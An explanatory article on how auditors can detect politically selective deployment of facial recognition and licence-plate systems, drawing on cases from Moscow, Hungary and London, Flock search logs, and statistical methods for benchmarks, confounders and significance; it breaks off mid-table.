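# Detecting politically selective deployment of a nominally neutral AI system

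## How a neutral system becomes partisan through its use

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can treat everyone it processes alike and still burden one political side more than another, because someone decides where, when and against whom to use it. The deployer is the body that makes these decisions, such as a police force, a ministry or a platform's moderation team, and is often separate from the developer that built the system. Selective deployment means applying a system to some places, times or people but not to others that also meet the deployer's stated criterion. Deployment is politically selective when these choices track political affiliation, opinion or activity even after accounting for legitimate reasons.

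A government can scan faces mainly at one party's rallies, and a platform can run its removal software mainly on one side's accounts. Either practice can make political activity riskier or harder for that side without any change to the code. The government or platform can still truthfully cite tests in which the software treated both sides the same.

### Four choices outside the model

How a model behaves on the cases it receives is a separate question from who chose those cases. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes the usual form of an automated decision, in which a model uses what is known about a person to make a prediction and a decision rule turns that prediction into a decision. Both steps happen after the person's case has reached the system. Evaluations of political even-handedness also start at that point, since they give a model matched inputs from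 both sides.

The deployer makes choices earlier, most obviously where, when and on whom to use the system. The Moscow metro is a plain example of the choice of whom to target. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), a comparison of six AI systems in six countries, reports that the city introduced the metro's facial recognition system, Sphera, to streamline fare payments. Police also use it for live facial recognition, which compares passing faces in real time with a watchlist of people the deployer is looking for. *The stalker state* (2023), by OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors repression, quotes court papers that show why people were on the list. On 22 August 2022 a Sphera operator texted police that a woman listed for taking part in a rally had entered a metro station, and officers had her leave the train. A system that matched every face in Moscow equally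 well would have produced the same alert.

The timing was political as well. OVD-Info counted at least 595 uses of facial recognition against dissenters, including 141 "preventive" detentions of people who might protest. Reuters' *Preventive detentions using facial recognition in 2022* shows that 121 of those detentions fell on three public holidays (37 on Victory Day, 43 on Russia Day and 41 on National Flag Day). These counts are minimums and cover only dissenters, so they can't be used to calculate how often the system picked out anyone else. That hardly matters for Moscow, because the police recorded the political ground in the file.

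The evidence from Hungary is less clear. Until 2025, its police could use facial recognition only for infractions that carried a custodial sentence. Amendments in force since 15 April 2025 extended it to every infraction, from jaywalking to attending a banned Pride march, according to Liberties' *Hungary’s new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act*, a legal analysis by four rights groups that oppose the change. The amendments changed the system's permitted uses and required no new model. As written, the rule covers jaywalkers as much as marchers, so whether it is applied selectively depends on where police use it. ECNL, one of the four groups, reports in *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* that there were facial recognition vans at the Budapest and Pécs Prides of 2025. These two sightings suggest selective use, but they cannot establish it without a count of the events where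 the vans were absent. In October 2026, under a new government, parliament began to unwind the surrounding law by cutting the LGBTQ "propaganda" restrictions from the 2021 child protection act, as Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions* (2026) reported.

The fourth choice, which is easy to miss, is where to set the decision threshold. Most systems produce a score, and the threshold is the score above which that output leads to an alert, a removal or another action. Suppose a platform scores posts for incitement, and in every region 1% of posts score above 0.9 and 3% score above 0.7. If the platform sets the threshold at 0.9 in one region and 0.7 in another, it flags three times as large a share of posts in the second, even though the model and the mix of posts are the same. A tester who runs the model at its default setting will not see this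 difference.

Different thresholds do not prove bad faith. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, treat setting the threshold as a separate choice made after the model is built, and they list group-specific thresholds among the known techniques for making a system fairer. A deployer might lower the threshold for one group to correct a known error in the scores, or to catch more of its opponents. Because the setting looks the same either way, an auditor has to ask for the reason.

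### The burden on each side

One can put these choices into a single expression. For a group g, let the burden be the share of the group that ends up on the receiving end of an action because of the system. Then:

burden on g = P(applied | g) × P(flagged | applied, g) × P(acted on | flagged, g)

The vertical bar means "given". P(applied | g) is the exposure rate, the share of the group's units to which the deployer applies the system. A unit is the zone, event, week, account or person that the deployment decision is about. P(flagged | applied, g) is the flag rate among those units, which depends on the model, the threshold and the characteristics of the people the system is applied to. P(acted on | flagged, g) is the action rate, the share of flags that someone follows up.

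In a hypothetical case, two sides each hold 100 events of 1,000 people. The model flags 1% of the people it scans. Police switch it on at 40 of side A's events and 10 of side B's, and stop half of the people it flags.

| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| People attending | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| People scanned | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| People flagged | 400 | 100 |
| People stopped | 200 | 50 |
| Burden | 0.20% | 0.05% |

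In the example, the system flags 400 people on side A and 100 on side B, so side A bears four times the burden. An auditor who tests the model on both crowds finds a 1% flag rate for each and correctly reports that the model is not biased. If every flag were a mistaken match, all 400 people on side A and all 100 on side B would be wrongly flagged.

Because the factors multiply, so do the ratios between the sides. Here the ratios for exposure, flagging and action are 4, 1 and 1, so the overall ratio is 4. A force that covered twice as many of side A's events and acted on twice the share of the flags on that side would also have an overall ratio of 4 (2 × 1 × 2), but it would need a different remedy. Ratios can also cancel out. *Racial bias as a multi‐stage, multi‐actor problem* (Grossman, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) criticizes earlier research on pretrial detention for looking only at the judge's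 final decision. In the US jurisdiction it studied, the pretrial agency recommended detention for Black defendants more often than for white defendants of similar risk, but the paper did not find that this carried through to release rates. An auditor of an AI system who measures only final outcomes can likewise miss a bias at an earlier stage.

Measured coverage also depends on whether one counts rallies or people. If police pick the largest rallies, the share of people they scan will exceed the share of rallies they cover.

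Selection at the start also changes who is present at the later stages. Suppose police scan all of side A's events but scan side B's only when they expect violence. The side B crowds they scan will then contain more people on the watchlist, so side B's flag rate will be higher. Anyone with only the alert log would conclude that the system burdens side B more.

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, address the equivalent problem in police stops, with race in place of party. If officers stop white civilians only on stronger suspicion, the white civilians in the records are on average more threatening than the minority civilians, so comparing how much force officers used on each group understates the bias. An analysis that ignores this estimates that New York police handcuffed about 10,000 Black and Hispanic civilians because of bias between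 2003 and 2013. The corrected estimate is about 56,000, though it depends on assumptions about how many stops were themselves discriminatory, which Knox and colleagues take from earlier research and admit are hard to verify. Gonçalves, Mello and Weisburst (2025), in *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force*, use a different method and also find that uncorrected records understate the disparity. They estimate that Black civilians made up 56% of arrestees in Chicago and Seattle but about 49% of the people at risk of arrest, and correcting for this doubled the measured racial disparity in force.

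Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* that analysts can still measure discrimination at a later stage of a process when an earlier stage selected people in a biased way. For example, police may discriminate in whom they arrest, and a prosecutor then decides whom to charge. An analyst can determine whether the prosecutor would have decided differently had the same file described a person of another race, if the analyst can see everything relevant that the prosecutor saw.

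Both positions can be right because they concern different quantities, but neither analysis starts early enough to cover selective deployment. Gaebler and colleagues show how to measure something like the action rate fairly, but not exposure. Knox and colleagues start when an officer sees a civilian. They warn that their analysis excludes the decision to send more officers to communities of colour, which could bias policing even if every encounter were fair. Selective deployment of an AI system involves the same kind of earlier decision, about whom the system is used on.

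### Four explanations for one disparity

Suppose a system burdens side A more than side B. This could have four different explanations, which people often confuse.

A biased model scores comparable people differently according to their group. Sania and colleagues describe one example, SlimmeCheck, a welfare fraud detector that Amsterdam built. In testing, its developers found that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch citizens or who had non-Western nationalities, and the city dismantled it after a series of bias audits. (These groups are national, not political.) Testing the model was the right way to find this fault, but "unbiased" always means unbiased by some measure. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025), a review of the field, points out that the standard statistical tests of fairness can all be satisfied at once only in rare circumstances, and that unequal treatment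 is not by itself unfair.

The table shows an unbiased model deployed in a biased way. The bias appears in the exposure rate, or in the flag rate if the deployer has varied the threshold or skewed the watchlist.

Biased action occurs when the model flags both sides alike but officers or moderators follow up more of one side's flags. Sania and colleagues cite auditors at the University of Essex who found that British operators of facial recognition vans had wide discretion over their use and that procedures varied between deployments. Such discretion makes both selective deployment and biased action possible, but it is not evidence that either occurred.

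Finally, the groups may behave differently. If side A's marches turn violent more often and the stated criterion is a risk of violence, a neutral deployer will cover more of side A's marches. Unequal conduct can raise both the exposure rate, as biased deployment would, and the flag rate, as a biased model would. The three factors alone therefore cannot distinguish these explanations. An auditor also needs to know which units met the criterion, including those where nobody used the system.

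In the fairness literature, Suresh and Guttag define "deployment bias" as a mismatch between the problem a model is meant to solve and the way people use it. Their example is a tool for predicting whether someone will commit a future crime, which courts then use to help set the length of a sentence. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms from AI, keeps that meaning. By this definition, a camera system that police use exactly as its makers intended, but only at one party's rallies, has no deployment bias. *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) comes closer to describing selective deployment. It notes that the group an AI application targets is never a random sample and that the unfairness may lie in how people came to be in it. But its example is a résumé filter whose applicants reflect decades of skewed recruitment, a social pattern that the employer inherits rather than a deployer's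 choice about where to use the system.

### Politics, race and income on one map

Detecting political selection requires different methods from detecting racial or economic selection. Police files often record race and benefit offices record income, but few deployers record party affiliation, so an auditor usually has to infer it from election results or attendance at an event. Political events also happen on particular dates, so a deployer can target one side by switching a system on for a single afternoon, which would make little sense for targeting an income group. People can also respond by staying at home. Liberties predicted that many Hungarians would do so, though ECNL reports a record turnout of 200,000 to 300,000 at Budapest Pride. Turnout figures don't show who stayed away, but this one is a reason not to assume that people were deterred.

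Racial, economic and political selection overlap on a map because in many places neighbourhoods differ by race, income and vote at once. Baumann's survey includes two cases in which racial and economic targeting coincided or nearly did. The crime prediction system PredPol disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods in the United States, and a Dutch system for detecting childcare benefit fraud fell hardest on low-income families and minorities. Neither finding is about party, and although an analyst who overlaid election results might well find a partisan pattern in both, that would not show that anybody had chosen targets by party. Political and minority targeting are also hard to separate at Pride marches, which are political assemblies whose participants largely belong to, or support, a minority.

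A confounder is a third factor that influences both of the things being compared and so creates a link between them. Suppose a city has equally many voters in its poor and rich districts. Party A takes 70% of the vote in the poor districts and 30% in the rich ones, and party B takes the rest. The deployer looks only at income, and covers 80% of poor districts and 20% of rich ones. Then 62% of party A's voters live under the system (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20%), against 38% of party B's. Yet within the poor districts, both parties' voters are equally exposed, and the same is true within the rich ones. Income is the confounder, and comparing districts of similar income removes the gap. Analysts can't make this correction for confounders they can't see. Gaebler and colleagues give the example of witness statements that prosecutors read but researchers never receive. If such statements were more common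 in white defendants' cases, a fair prosecutor could look biased, or a biased one could look fair.

Chance is the other rival explanation. If each side had only 20 events, and police used the system at 8 of side A's and 2 of side B's, the rates would still be 40% and 10%. If those ten uses were spread at random over the forty events, a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, would occur about 6.5% of the time. This is the p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the deployer ignored side. Researchers conventionally want a p-value below 5%, so this fourfold disparity would not meet that standard. With 100 events a side, the same rates give a p-value below 0.001%. A p-value is not the probability that the deployer is innocent, and even a tiny one does not help rule out a confounder.

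A false positive can mean a person or post that the AI system wrongly flags, or a neutral deployer that looks biased to an auditor by chance. An auditor who tests 100 neutral police forces at the conventional 5% significance level should expect to wrongly accuse up to five of them. Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real bias. If police deployed the system at 40% of side A's events and 10% of side B's, deciding independently each time, an auditor with 20 events per side would get a p-value below 5% only about half the time. A finding of "no significant disparity" from a few dozen events is therefore weak evidence of neutrality.

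## Stating the allegation and choosing a fair comparison

An auditor can test a complaint such as "the police point their cameras at our side" only after specifying which decisions are in question and what neutral decisions would have looked like. Before seeing any results, the auditor should define the unit, the political variable and how to measure it, the period, and the criterion the deployer claims to follow. A testable version might read: "Between January and June, the police used live facial recognition at a larger share of side A's marches than of side B's, among marches they had rated a medium or high risk of disorder." Here the unit is a march, the political variable is its cause, and the criterion is the risk rating.

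Each way of measuring politics has a weakness. Vote share comes from official counts and works well for comparing zones, but the people who vote in a zone may not be the people who walk past its cameras. The party that runs the local government is easier to record, but using it treats a district won with 51% of the vote the same as one won with 80%. The cause of a march is closer to what people usually allege, though someone has to classify the marches and should do so without knowing where the cameras were. For accounts on a platform, the auditor will often need software to infer each account's stance, and it may make more mistakes on one side than on the other.

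The allegation and the comparison have to be set before anyone looks at the records, because the same records can support opposite stories. *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026) reports that Newham council called in January 2023 for police to stop using the technology in the borough, and that Islington council did so in July 2024. Garbett is a Green Party member of the London Assembly and wants the police to stop using it everywhere. Police had used the technology 31 times in Newham since that council's call, and four times in Islington since 2020. Someone who looked up Newham first could allege that the police were punishing a council that opposed them, while someone who started with Islington could praise them for deferring to one.

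Flexibility in choosing the test also produces false alarms. An auditor who allows four political measures, three periods and two kinds of unit has 24 versions of the test to choose from. If the versions were independent, a neutral deployer would fail at least one of them at the 5% level about 71% of the time. In practice the versions overlap, which lowers the figure but leaves it well above 5%.

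Even counting units takes some care. The Metropolitan Police, London's main police force, lists its uses of live facial recognition in a public register, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). Up to 16 October, it had 15 entries for events, and eight of them were for the same four sites on 30 and 31 August. An auditor could count these eight entries as eight deployments, two days or one event, and each choice would give a different exposure rate.

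### Residents, passers-by and eligible sites

A count of deployments means little without a benchmark, the pattern of use expected of a neutral deployer. An auditor could compare deployments with an area's residents, the people present there, or the eligible set, meaning every unit that meets the stated criterion, whether or not the deployer used the system on it.

Resident population is the easiest benchmark to obtain and usually the worst. Garbett ranks London's boroughs by deployments per 100,000 residents since 2020. Westminster comes first at 36.72, Croydon second at 14.08 and Barnet last at 0.26, and Garbett treats the top of the list as evidence of disproportionate use. But Westminster has only about 200,000 residents, and its shops and theatres draw crowds of people who live elsewhere. A single deployment at Oxford Circus on 12 February 2026 scanned an estimated 41,000 faces in under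 five hours. A politically neutral police force that deployed where the crowds were would therefore appear, by this measure, to be unfairly targeting Westminster's voters.

Counting the people present fixes that problem and is the right benchmark for asking who bears the burden, but the figures are harder to get. The police register gives an estimate of how many faces were seen in each deployment, but not whose they were, and it has no figures for streets without cameras. The deployer may also have chosen locations for reasons other than crowds. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, a High Court judgment on the London policy, Holgate and Farbey (2026) quote evidence from Lindsey Chiswick, who is responsible for facial recognition at the Metropolitan Police, that footfall was not a criterion. The rate was 97.29 faces a minute at the Westfield shopping centre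 in Shepherd's Bush and 8.81 at Thornton Heath, and both places qualified as crime hotspots. Chiswick accepted that crowds and crime often go together.

The eligible set is the better benchmark for testing whether the deployer picked a side, because it holds constant the deployer's stated reason. For most London deployments that reason is the hotspot rule, which took effect on 11 September 2024. Police divide the map into fixed hexagons with 200-metre sides. A hexagon is a hotspot if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime there is rising, is in the top quarter for its command area, one of the force's districts in London. Police score each hexagon on the number of crimes over three years, the harm those crimes did, and the number of days with a crime. They then adjust the score for the surrounding hexagons, so that offences just over a boundary still count. The rule lets police rely on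 crime data, intelligence reports or "operational experience".

Because each command area has its own ranking, a street in a quiet suburb can qualify with less crime than a street in the centre that fails. An auditor should therefore compare used and unused hexagons within the same command area, using the list as it stood on the day of each deployment. Chiswick's statement of October 2025 named Knightsbridge among the busy places that would not meet the hotspot criteria, yet on 13 April 2026 the police deployed on Brompton Road, Knightsbridge, and registered the reason as a crime hotspot. This could have an innocent explanation: the rankings may have changed, one hexagon may have qualified when its neighbours did not, or the cameras may have stood on an access route to a nearby hotspot, which the policy allows. Only the list from that day would show which explanation is correct.

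### Which reasons to count

Choosing an eligible set means deciding which differences between places justify treating them differently. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) compares this to choosing the control variables in a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. An analyst can control for too little or too much.

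Omitted-variable bias arises when an analysis leaves out a legitimate reason for a decision, as when researchers never see the witness statements that prosecutors read. Something similar could happen in London, where neighbourhoods with more Black African residents tend to be more deprived, according to Trust for London's *Census 2021 deep dive*. If deprived neighbourhoods also have more crime, an analyst who leaves out crime will attribute some of the hotspot rule's effect to race.

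Included-variable bias comes from controlling for a variable through which the selection operates. Jung and colleagues take their main example from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. The company required a high-school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black employees and had little to do with job performance. An analyst who compared only employees with diplomas would have understated the racial gap, because the diploma rule created that gap. Redlining, in which US lenders refused mortgages to borrowers in minority neighbourhoods, also disappears from any analysis that controls for neighbourhood.

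In policing, controlling for past arrests can hide a gap in deployment, because arrest counts depend partly on where police have patrolled. Suppose side A and side B each have 100 zones with the same amount of crime. Police have patrolled side A's zones more heavily for years, so 60 of them have high arrest counts, against 20 of side B's. The police now put cameras in half of the high-arrest zones and a tenth of the others on each side, which covers 34 of side A's zones and 18 of side B's. Controlling for arrests removes this gap, because the two sides have the same camera rate among high-arrest zones (50%) and among the rest (10%).

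The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier income example, where removing the gap was correct. No statistical test on these figures can distinguish the two cases. The auditor has to find out how the variable came about, and whether it measures something that would justify a deployment or only the deployer's past attention.

The inputs to the hotspot score therefore matter. Police officers told Garbett that arrests made through facial recognition do not feed into an area's crime rate, which depends on the crimes committed there. In February 2026 Garbett was still waiting for written confirmation. If the officers are right, these arrests cannot directly raise an area's score and so justify sending the cameras back. But recorded crime can still depend on where officers look, especially for offences such as drug possession, which seldom have a victim to report them.

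Jung and colleagues propose a way to avoid controlling for too many or too few factors. They first use all the available information, including race, to estimate the chance that searching a person would turn up a weapon. Then they compare how often officers searched people of different races with the same estimated risk, using no other controls. Lastly, they check how much an unrecorded factor could change the result. In 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011, they found that officers searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people with the same estimated risk. The gap was substantially larger than in a standard regression that controlled for all the available information. The finding does not cover political party or decisions about where to send equipment.

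An auditor of deployment could adapt the method by estimating how many wanted people a camera would find at each site and comparing sites with equal estimates. This requires the deployer to have a measurable objective. The estimates are also difficult to make because the police learn how many wanted people a site yields only if they go there.

### The 92 deployments out of 180

The published figures on where London's police use facial recognition also concern race rather than party, but they illustrate how much the benchmark matters. The London Assembly's *Over half of all facial recognition deployments last year took place in…* (2025), a press release with figures compiled by Green Party researchers, reports that 92 of the 180 deployments in 2024 were in areas with a higher proportion of Black residents than the London average. It presents this as disproportionate surveillance.

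Whether 92 is high depends on p, the share of eligible areas that have an above-average proportion of Black residents. If police chose eligible areas at random, about 180 × p deployments would fall in such areas. The z-score measures how far the actual count is from that expectation, in standard deviations:

z = (k − np) / √(np(1 − p))

Here k is 92 and n is 180. If p is 50%, the expected count is 90 and z is about 0.3, a difference that chance often produces. If p is 40%, the expected count is 72 and z is about 3.0. Chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, only about 0.2% of the time. Whether 92 deployments are strong evidence of selection therefore depends on p. The conventional 5% standard corresponds to a z of about 2, which the count exceeds when p is below roughly 44%.

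The press release does not give p. A first approximation is the share of all London wards (the electoral districts within boroughs) that exceed the average, which can be counted from the ethnic group tables in the Greater London Authority's *2021 census wards ethnicity language identity religion*. It is probably below half, since areas with very large Black populations, such as Thornton Heath at 40.1%, pull the average above the typical ward. But the police choose among qualifying hexagons, so p should be the share of those that exceed the average, and calculating it requires the police's list of hotspots as well as the census tables. An earlier policy governed deployments until the hotspot rule began on 11 September 2024, so the list would not apply to most of that year, and an auditor should split the year at that date.

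The classification of areas is also rough. The researchers worked from borough-level data and describe their ward codes as approximate. Garbett had requested more precise locations but did not receive them. If five deployments were misclassified, z would change by about 0.75.

A bigger problem is that the formula assumes 180 separate choices, while police return to the same places. The 280 hotspot deployments in the 2026 Metropolitan Police register took place at about 87 locations, if one counts neighbouring addresses as a single location. Thirty were on one street, North End in Croydon. The make-up of the surrounding area is practically the same on every visit, so thirty visits give little more evidence than one about how police choose areas. To allow for this, one can divide z by √D, where

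D = Σnᵢ² / n

and nᵢ is the number of deployments at site i. If police had used 60 sites three times each in 2024, D would be 3. In the 2026 register D is about 6.5, roughly half of it due to North End, which means that the 280 deployments carry about as much information as 43 independent choices. The table applies both values to the 2024 count.

| Share of eligible areas with an above-average Black population | Expected count | z, 180 separate choices | z, 60 sites used three times each | z, reuse as uneven as in 2026 |
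|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 45% | 81 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 40% | 72 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 35% | 63 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

The count would not be statistically significant even if only 35% of eligible areas were of this kind, assuming reuse was as uneven as in 2026. Reuse may have been less uneven in 2024, since the fixed cameras in Croydon only came into use in October 2025. The correction is also severe because it treats every return as automatic. If officers make a new decision each week to go back to Croydon, each of those decisions is open to question.

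Fixed cameras fit the assumption better. The Metropolitan Police's *100 arrests following new live facial recognition pilot in Croydon* describes cameras mounted on street furniture at both ends of the high street. Police Professional's *MPS plans static LFR rollout in the West End* (2026) reports that the force planned to add more across the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Once a camera is mounted, every later deployment that uses it takes place at the same location. None of this reduces the burden on people who shop in North End, whose faces the police scan on every visit.

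Garbett's 2026 report uses a different measure, the White share of residents. In 2025, 145 deployments (63%) were in wards where that share was below the London average, and 86 were in wards where it was above. This 63% and the 51% for 2024 do not show a trend, because they describe different sets of wards and each needs its own benchmark.

### How much of London the hotspot rule permits

The parties in the High Court case disputed the size of the eligible set. The claimants were Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom the system had wrongly matched, and Silkie Carlo, director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch. They argued that the policy let police deploy almost anywhere busy. Their expert, Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London, estimated that 47% of the police district could count as a crime hotspot and that another 38% was close enough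 to be used as an access route, for a total of 85%. The police estimated 25% for hotspots and 7.6% for the parts of hotspots where they could place cameras. Utley then limited the analysis to roads and paths and got 62%.

| Estimate | What it counts | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Utley, 47% + 38% | Hotspots, plus everything within 300 m of them | All land |
| Utley, 52% + 10% | Roads and paths in hotspots, plus access routes | All roads and paths |
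| Police, 25% | Hotspots | All land |
| Police, 7.6% | Public space in hotspots where cameras could stand | All land |

Much of the gap comes from dividing by different totals. Police fairly objected that the 85% included back gardens, private buildings and the Thames, and counted every point within 300 metres of a hotspot as an access route. Their 7.6% leaves such places out of the numerator but keeps them in the denominator. By their own figures, cameras could stand on about 30% of hotspot land (7.6 ÷ 25). If the same is true of the rest of London, hotspots contain about 25% of all the places where a camera could stand, and this is the figure to compare with Utley's 52%. The other 10 points in Utley's total are access routes, which the 7.6% does not cover.

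The remaining twofold difference probably comes from the word "or" in the rule. A hexagon can qualify by being in the top quarter for its crime rate or for the rise in crime. If the same hexagons led both rankings, 25% would qualify, the same share as with a single ranking. About 44% would qualify if the rankings were unrelated, and 50% if their top quarters never overlapped. Utley's 47% of land is within that range. Utley also used public data and a grid of squares instead of the police's hexagons, which could account for some of the difference.

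A criterion that most possible camera sites in a city meet cannot explain why the police chose some of those sites over others. Suppose a city has 1,000 possible sites and 620 meet the criterion, 310 in side A's neighbourhoods and 310 in side B's. The police use 60 sites, all on side A. Every one meets the criterion, so an inspector who checks for compliance will find nothing wrong. But the 310 sites on side B meet it too, so it cannot explain why the police chose none of them.

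Using the lower police figure leaves nearly as much of the choice of locations unexplained. London has room for about 15,000 hexagons of this size, so the top quarter is almost 3,800. The police carried out hotspot deployments at about 87 locations in the first nine and a half months of 2026. Some hotspots will have nowhere to put a van, but the rule still leaves dozens of candidates for each location used.

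The police reply that a deployment must meet several conditions, and the location rule is only one of them. Officers can use the cameras at a hotspot only to find people on a watchlist. They must identify the main types of offence there and base the watchlist partly on them. A senior officer must judge the deployment proportionate, taking into account any deterrent effect on protest, and a central group weighs competing bids for the equipment. Holgate and Farbey accepted this reply and criticized Utley's analysis for covering only one condition. They found the policy lawful, which is a separate question from whether police have applied it neutrally.

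These conditions narrow the choice only to the extent that they would have ruled out the sites police did not use. The watchlist condition seems to rule out few of them. The police's barrister accepted that several categories of people on hotspot watchlists, including anyone wanted by the courts, need no connection to the location. The hotspot watchlists in the 2026 register all have between about 15,000 and 19,000 names, wherever the cameras were. Lists of similar length can hold different people, and the police describe each one as bespoke, but nothing in the register suggests that police choose one high street over another because of the watchlist.

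The proportionality condition could rule out many more sites. But officers assess proportionality only for proposed sites, so there is no form for a hotspot that nobody proposed. To show that the other conditions explain their choices, the police would have to produce the applications they refused, or their reasons for prioritizing some hotspots over others.

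## Getting records of where, when and on whom a system was used

The police hold the list of hotspots and the refused applications that would settle the London question. A deployer's internal logs are the best source for an audit because they can cover every use of a system, including uses nobody outside noticed. The next best source is published registers, followed by public-records requests, procurement contracts, and leaks and court papers. Measurement from outside gives the least detail, but the deployer plays no part in producing it.

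### Logs, registers, contracts and court papers

*Whose Tweets are Surveilled for the Police* (2020) used internal log files to audit DigitalStakeout, software that monitored social media for police in Corvallis, Oregon. The logs did not list all the keywords behind the software's narcotics search, so the researchers inferred the likely ones from the posts it had flagged, then checked them against a few that the metadata did contain. They also compared the race of flagged users with that of people who geotagged tweets in the town, and found small differences that were not statistically significant. They did not examine users' party affiliation.

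Deployers sometimes audit themselves. Atlanta reviewed its police department's searches in the system run by Flock Safety, a US company whose roadside cameras photograph the licence plate of every passing car. Abusaid (2026) reported in *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers* that the city marked about 79 of 115,578 searches (0.07%) for further review. A review like this checks whether each search looks proper by itself, so it could miss a force that searches for one side's cars far more often than the other's.

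A published register contains what the deployer chooses to release. London's register of facial recognition, for example, omits the deployments that senior officers refused. Some US police departments publish the time, purpose and route of every drone flight, though the American Civil Liberties Union found that many purposes were missing or vague. The European Union makes platforms file their moderation decisions in a public database. An auditor can check whether a register is complete by finding deployments in other sources, such as press photographs, and counting how many of them the register includes.

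Public-records requests can obtain the logs themselves, though with delays and redactions. Contracts show what a deployer bought and when, but seldom where the deployer used it. Researchers have used contracts to date Chinese police purchases of facial recognition. The Atlas of Surveillance, a public database of US police technology, has more than 15,000 entries from over 6,000 jurisdictions, and its compilers say these are only a small part of the total.

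Leaks and court papers are better evidence of motive, as the Moscow metro files were. Racket's *Taking Names, Recording Plates* (2026) describes court documents on how the US Homeland Security Department monitored protesters in Minnesota. The department opened one investigation four days after Alex Pretti was fatally shot while filming immigration officers. Such papers can prove that an agency watched a particular group, but they can't provide an exposure rate because cases reach court for reasons unrelated to how typical they are.

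### Counting cameras and following officers

Sheng, Yao and Goel (2021), in *Surveilling Surveillance*, counted cameras in Google Street View images. They started with an existing list of camera locations in San Francisco, hand-labelled images from near those locations, and trained a computer vision model on them. In images not used for training, 58% of the objects the model marked were cameras (its precision), and it found 63% of the cameras present (its recall).

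They then ran the model on images from 100,000 random points on the roads of each of 16 cities, and people checked everything it marked. Checking removes false detections but can't recover missed cameras, so the estimate has to allow for them:

cameras = n / (c × r)

Here n is the number of confirmed cameras, c is the share of the city's roadside that the images cover, and r is the recall. In Boston, n was 516 and c was about 0.50, which gives roughly 1,600 cameras. Density ranged from 0.16 cameras per kilometre of road in Los Angeles to 0.95 in Seoul.

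In the ten US cities, an image was about twice as likely to contain a camera if it came from an area where half the residents belonged to a racial or ethnic minority than if it came from one where a tenth did (0.38% against 0.2%). Cameras remained more common in areas with more minority residents after the researchers adjusted for land use. The finding concerns race. It covers private cameras as well as police ones, and may include broken ones, because the images don't show who owns a camera or whether it works. The images were also older than intended because a coding error selected the oldest available image at each point instead of the newest.

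The estimate of 10,100 cameras in New York is well below the 18,000 that the city's police could reportedly access. An undercount distorts a comparison between neighbourhoods only if it is uneven. If the model found 70% of the cameras in one party's districts and 50% in the other's, the first party's districts would appear to have 40% more cameras even if the true numbers were equal. Sheng and colleagues measured recall only in San Francisco, so they could not rule out an uneven undercount.

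Street imagery is uneven too. *Artifacts of Idiosyncracy in Global Street View Data* (2025) found 12 to 14 images per suburban street in well-covered parts of Los Angeles, such as Beverly Hills, and as few as 4 or 5 in poorly covered ones, such as Compton. This would distort a simple count of cameras across all available images. Sheng and colleagues largely avoided the problem by choosing points along the roads and using one image at each.

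Flock does not publish its cameras' locations, but volunteers map them. SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* (2026) reports that the volunteer site DeFlock had mapped 133,607 licence-plate readers by 20 August 2026, about 82% of them Flock's. Seets (2026), in *What We Know*, an analysis for the Pew Research Center, used another crowdsourced map and counted more than 100,000 Flock cameras. These maps are risky evidence for a political audit because, if opponents of surveillance do most of the mapping, the cameras near them will be the best recorded and their side will seem the most watched.

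Police also use mobile systems, such as plate readers on patrol cars, and for these an auditor can measure where officers go. *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence* (Chen, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) used anonymized smartphone data to follow nearly 10,000 officers in 21 large US cities. Officers spent 0.36% more time in a neighbourhood for each extra percentage point of Black residents, or nearly a fifth more time in a neighbourhood that is 60% Black than in one that is 10% Black. This gap, which again concerns race rather than politics, persisted after controls for population density, socioeconomic status and crime-driven demand for policing.

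The phones were anonymous, so the researchers had to infer which ones officers carried, and any errors in that step would affect the result. A draft that Chen and colleagues circulated in February 2023 put the figure at 0.27%, so the estimate rose by a third before publication. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, the disparity was generally absent in the first hour of officers' shifts and appeared around the third hour. That would suggest it comes less from the beats that commanders assign than from where officers go later. Location data can therefore help identify whose decisions to investigate, but they do not show whether an officer used any particular system on arrival.

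### Twelve million licence-plate searches

Flock's search logs provide the largest public body of evidence on politically sensitive use of an AI system. Flock's cameras record each car's plate, colour, make and model, and police can search the records by any of these. Before searching, an officer types a few words in a "reason" field. The ACLU explains that this entry then appears in the log of every agency whose cameras the search covered, and that 75% of Flock's police customers share their data nationally. A records request to one small town can therefore return searches by thousands of other agencies.

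The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, used such requests to obtain records of more than 12 million searches by more than 3,900 agencies, logged between December 2024 and October 2025. It looked for "protest" and related terms in the reason field. Some entries named a movement. Where an entry said only "protest", EFF matched it to a demonstration it coincided with. It found hundreds of protest-related searches by more than 50 agencies.

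| Agency | Reason logged | Searches | Related event or group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaumont police, Texas | "KINGS DAY PROTEST" | 6 | No Kings |
| Carson City sheriff, Nevada | "protest" | 3 | 50501 |
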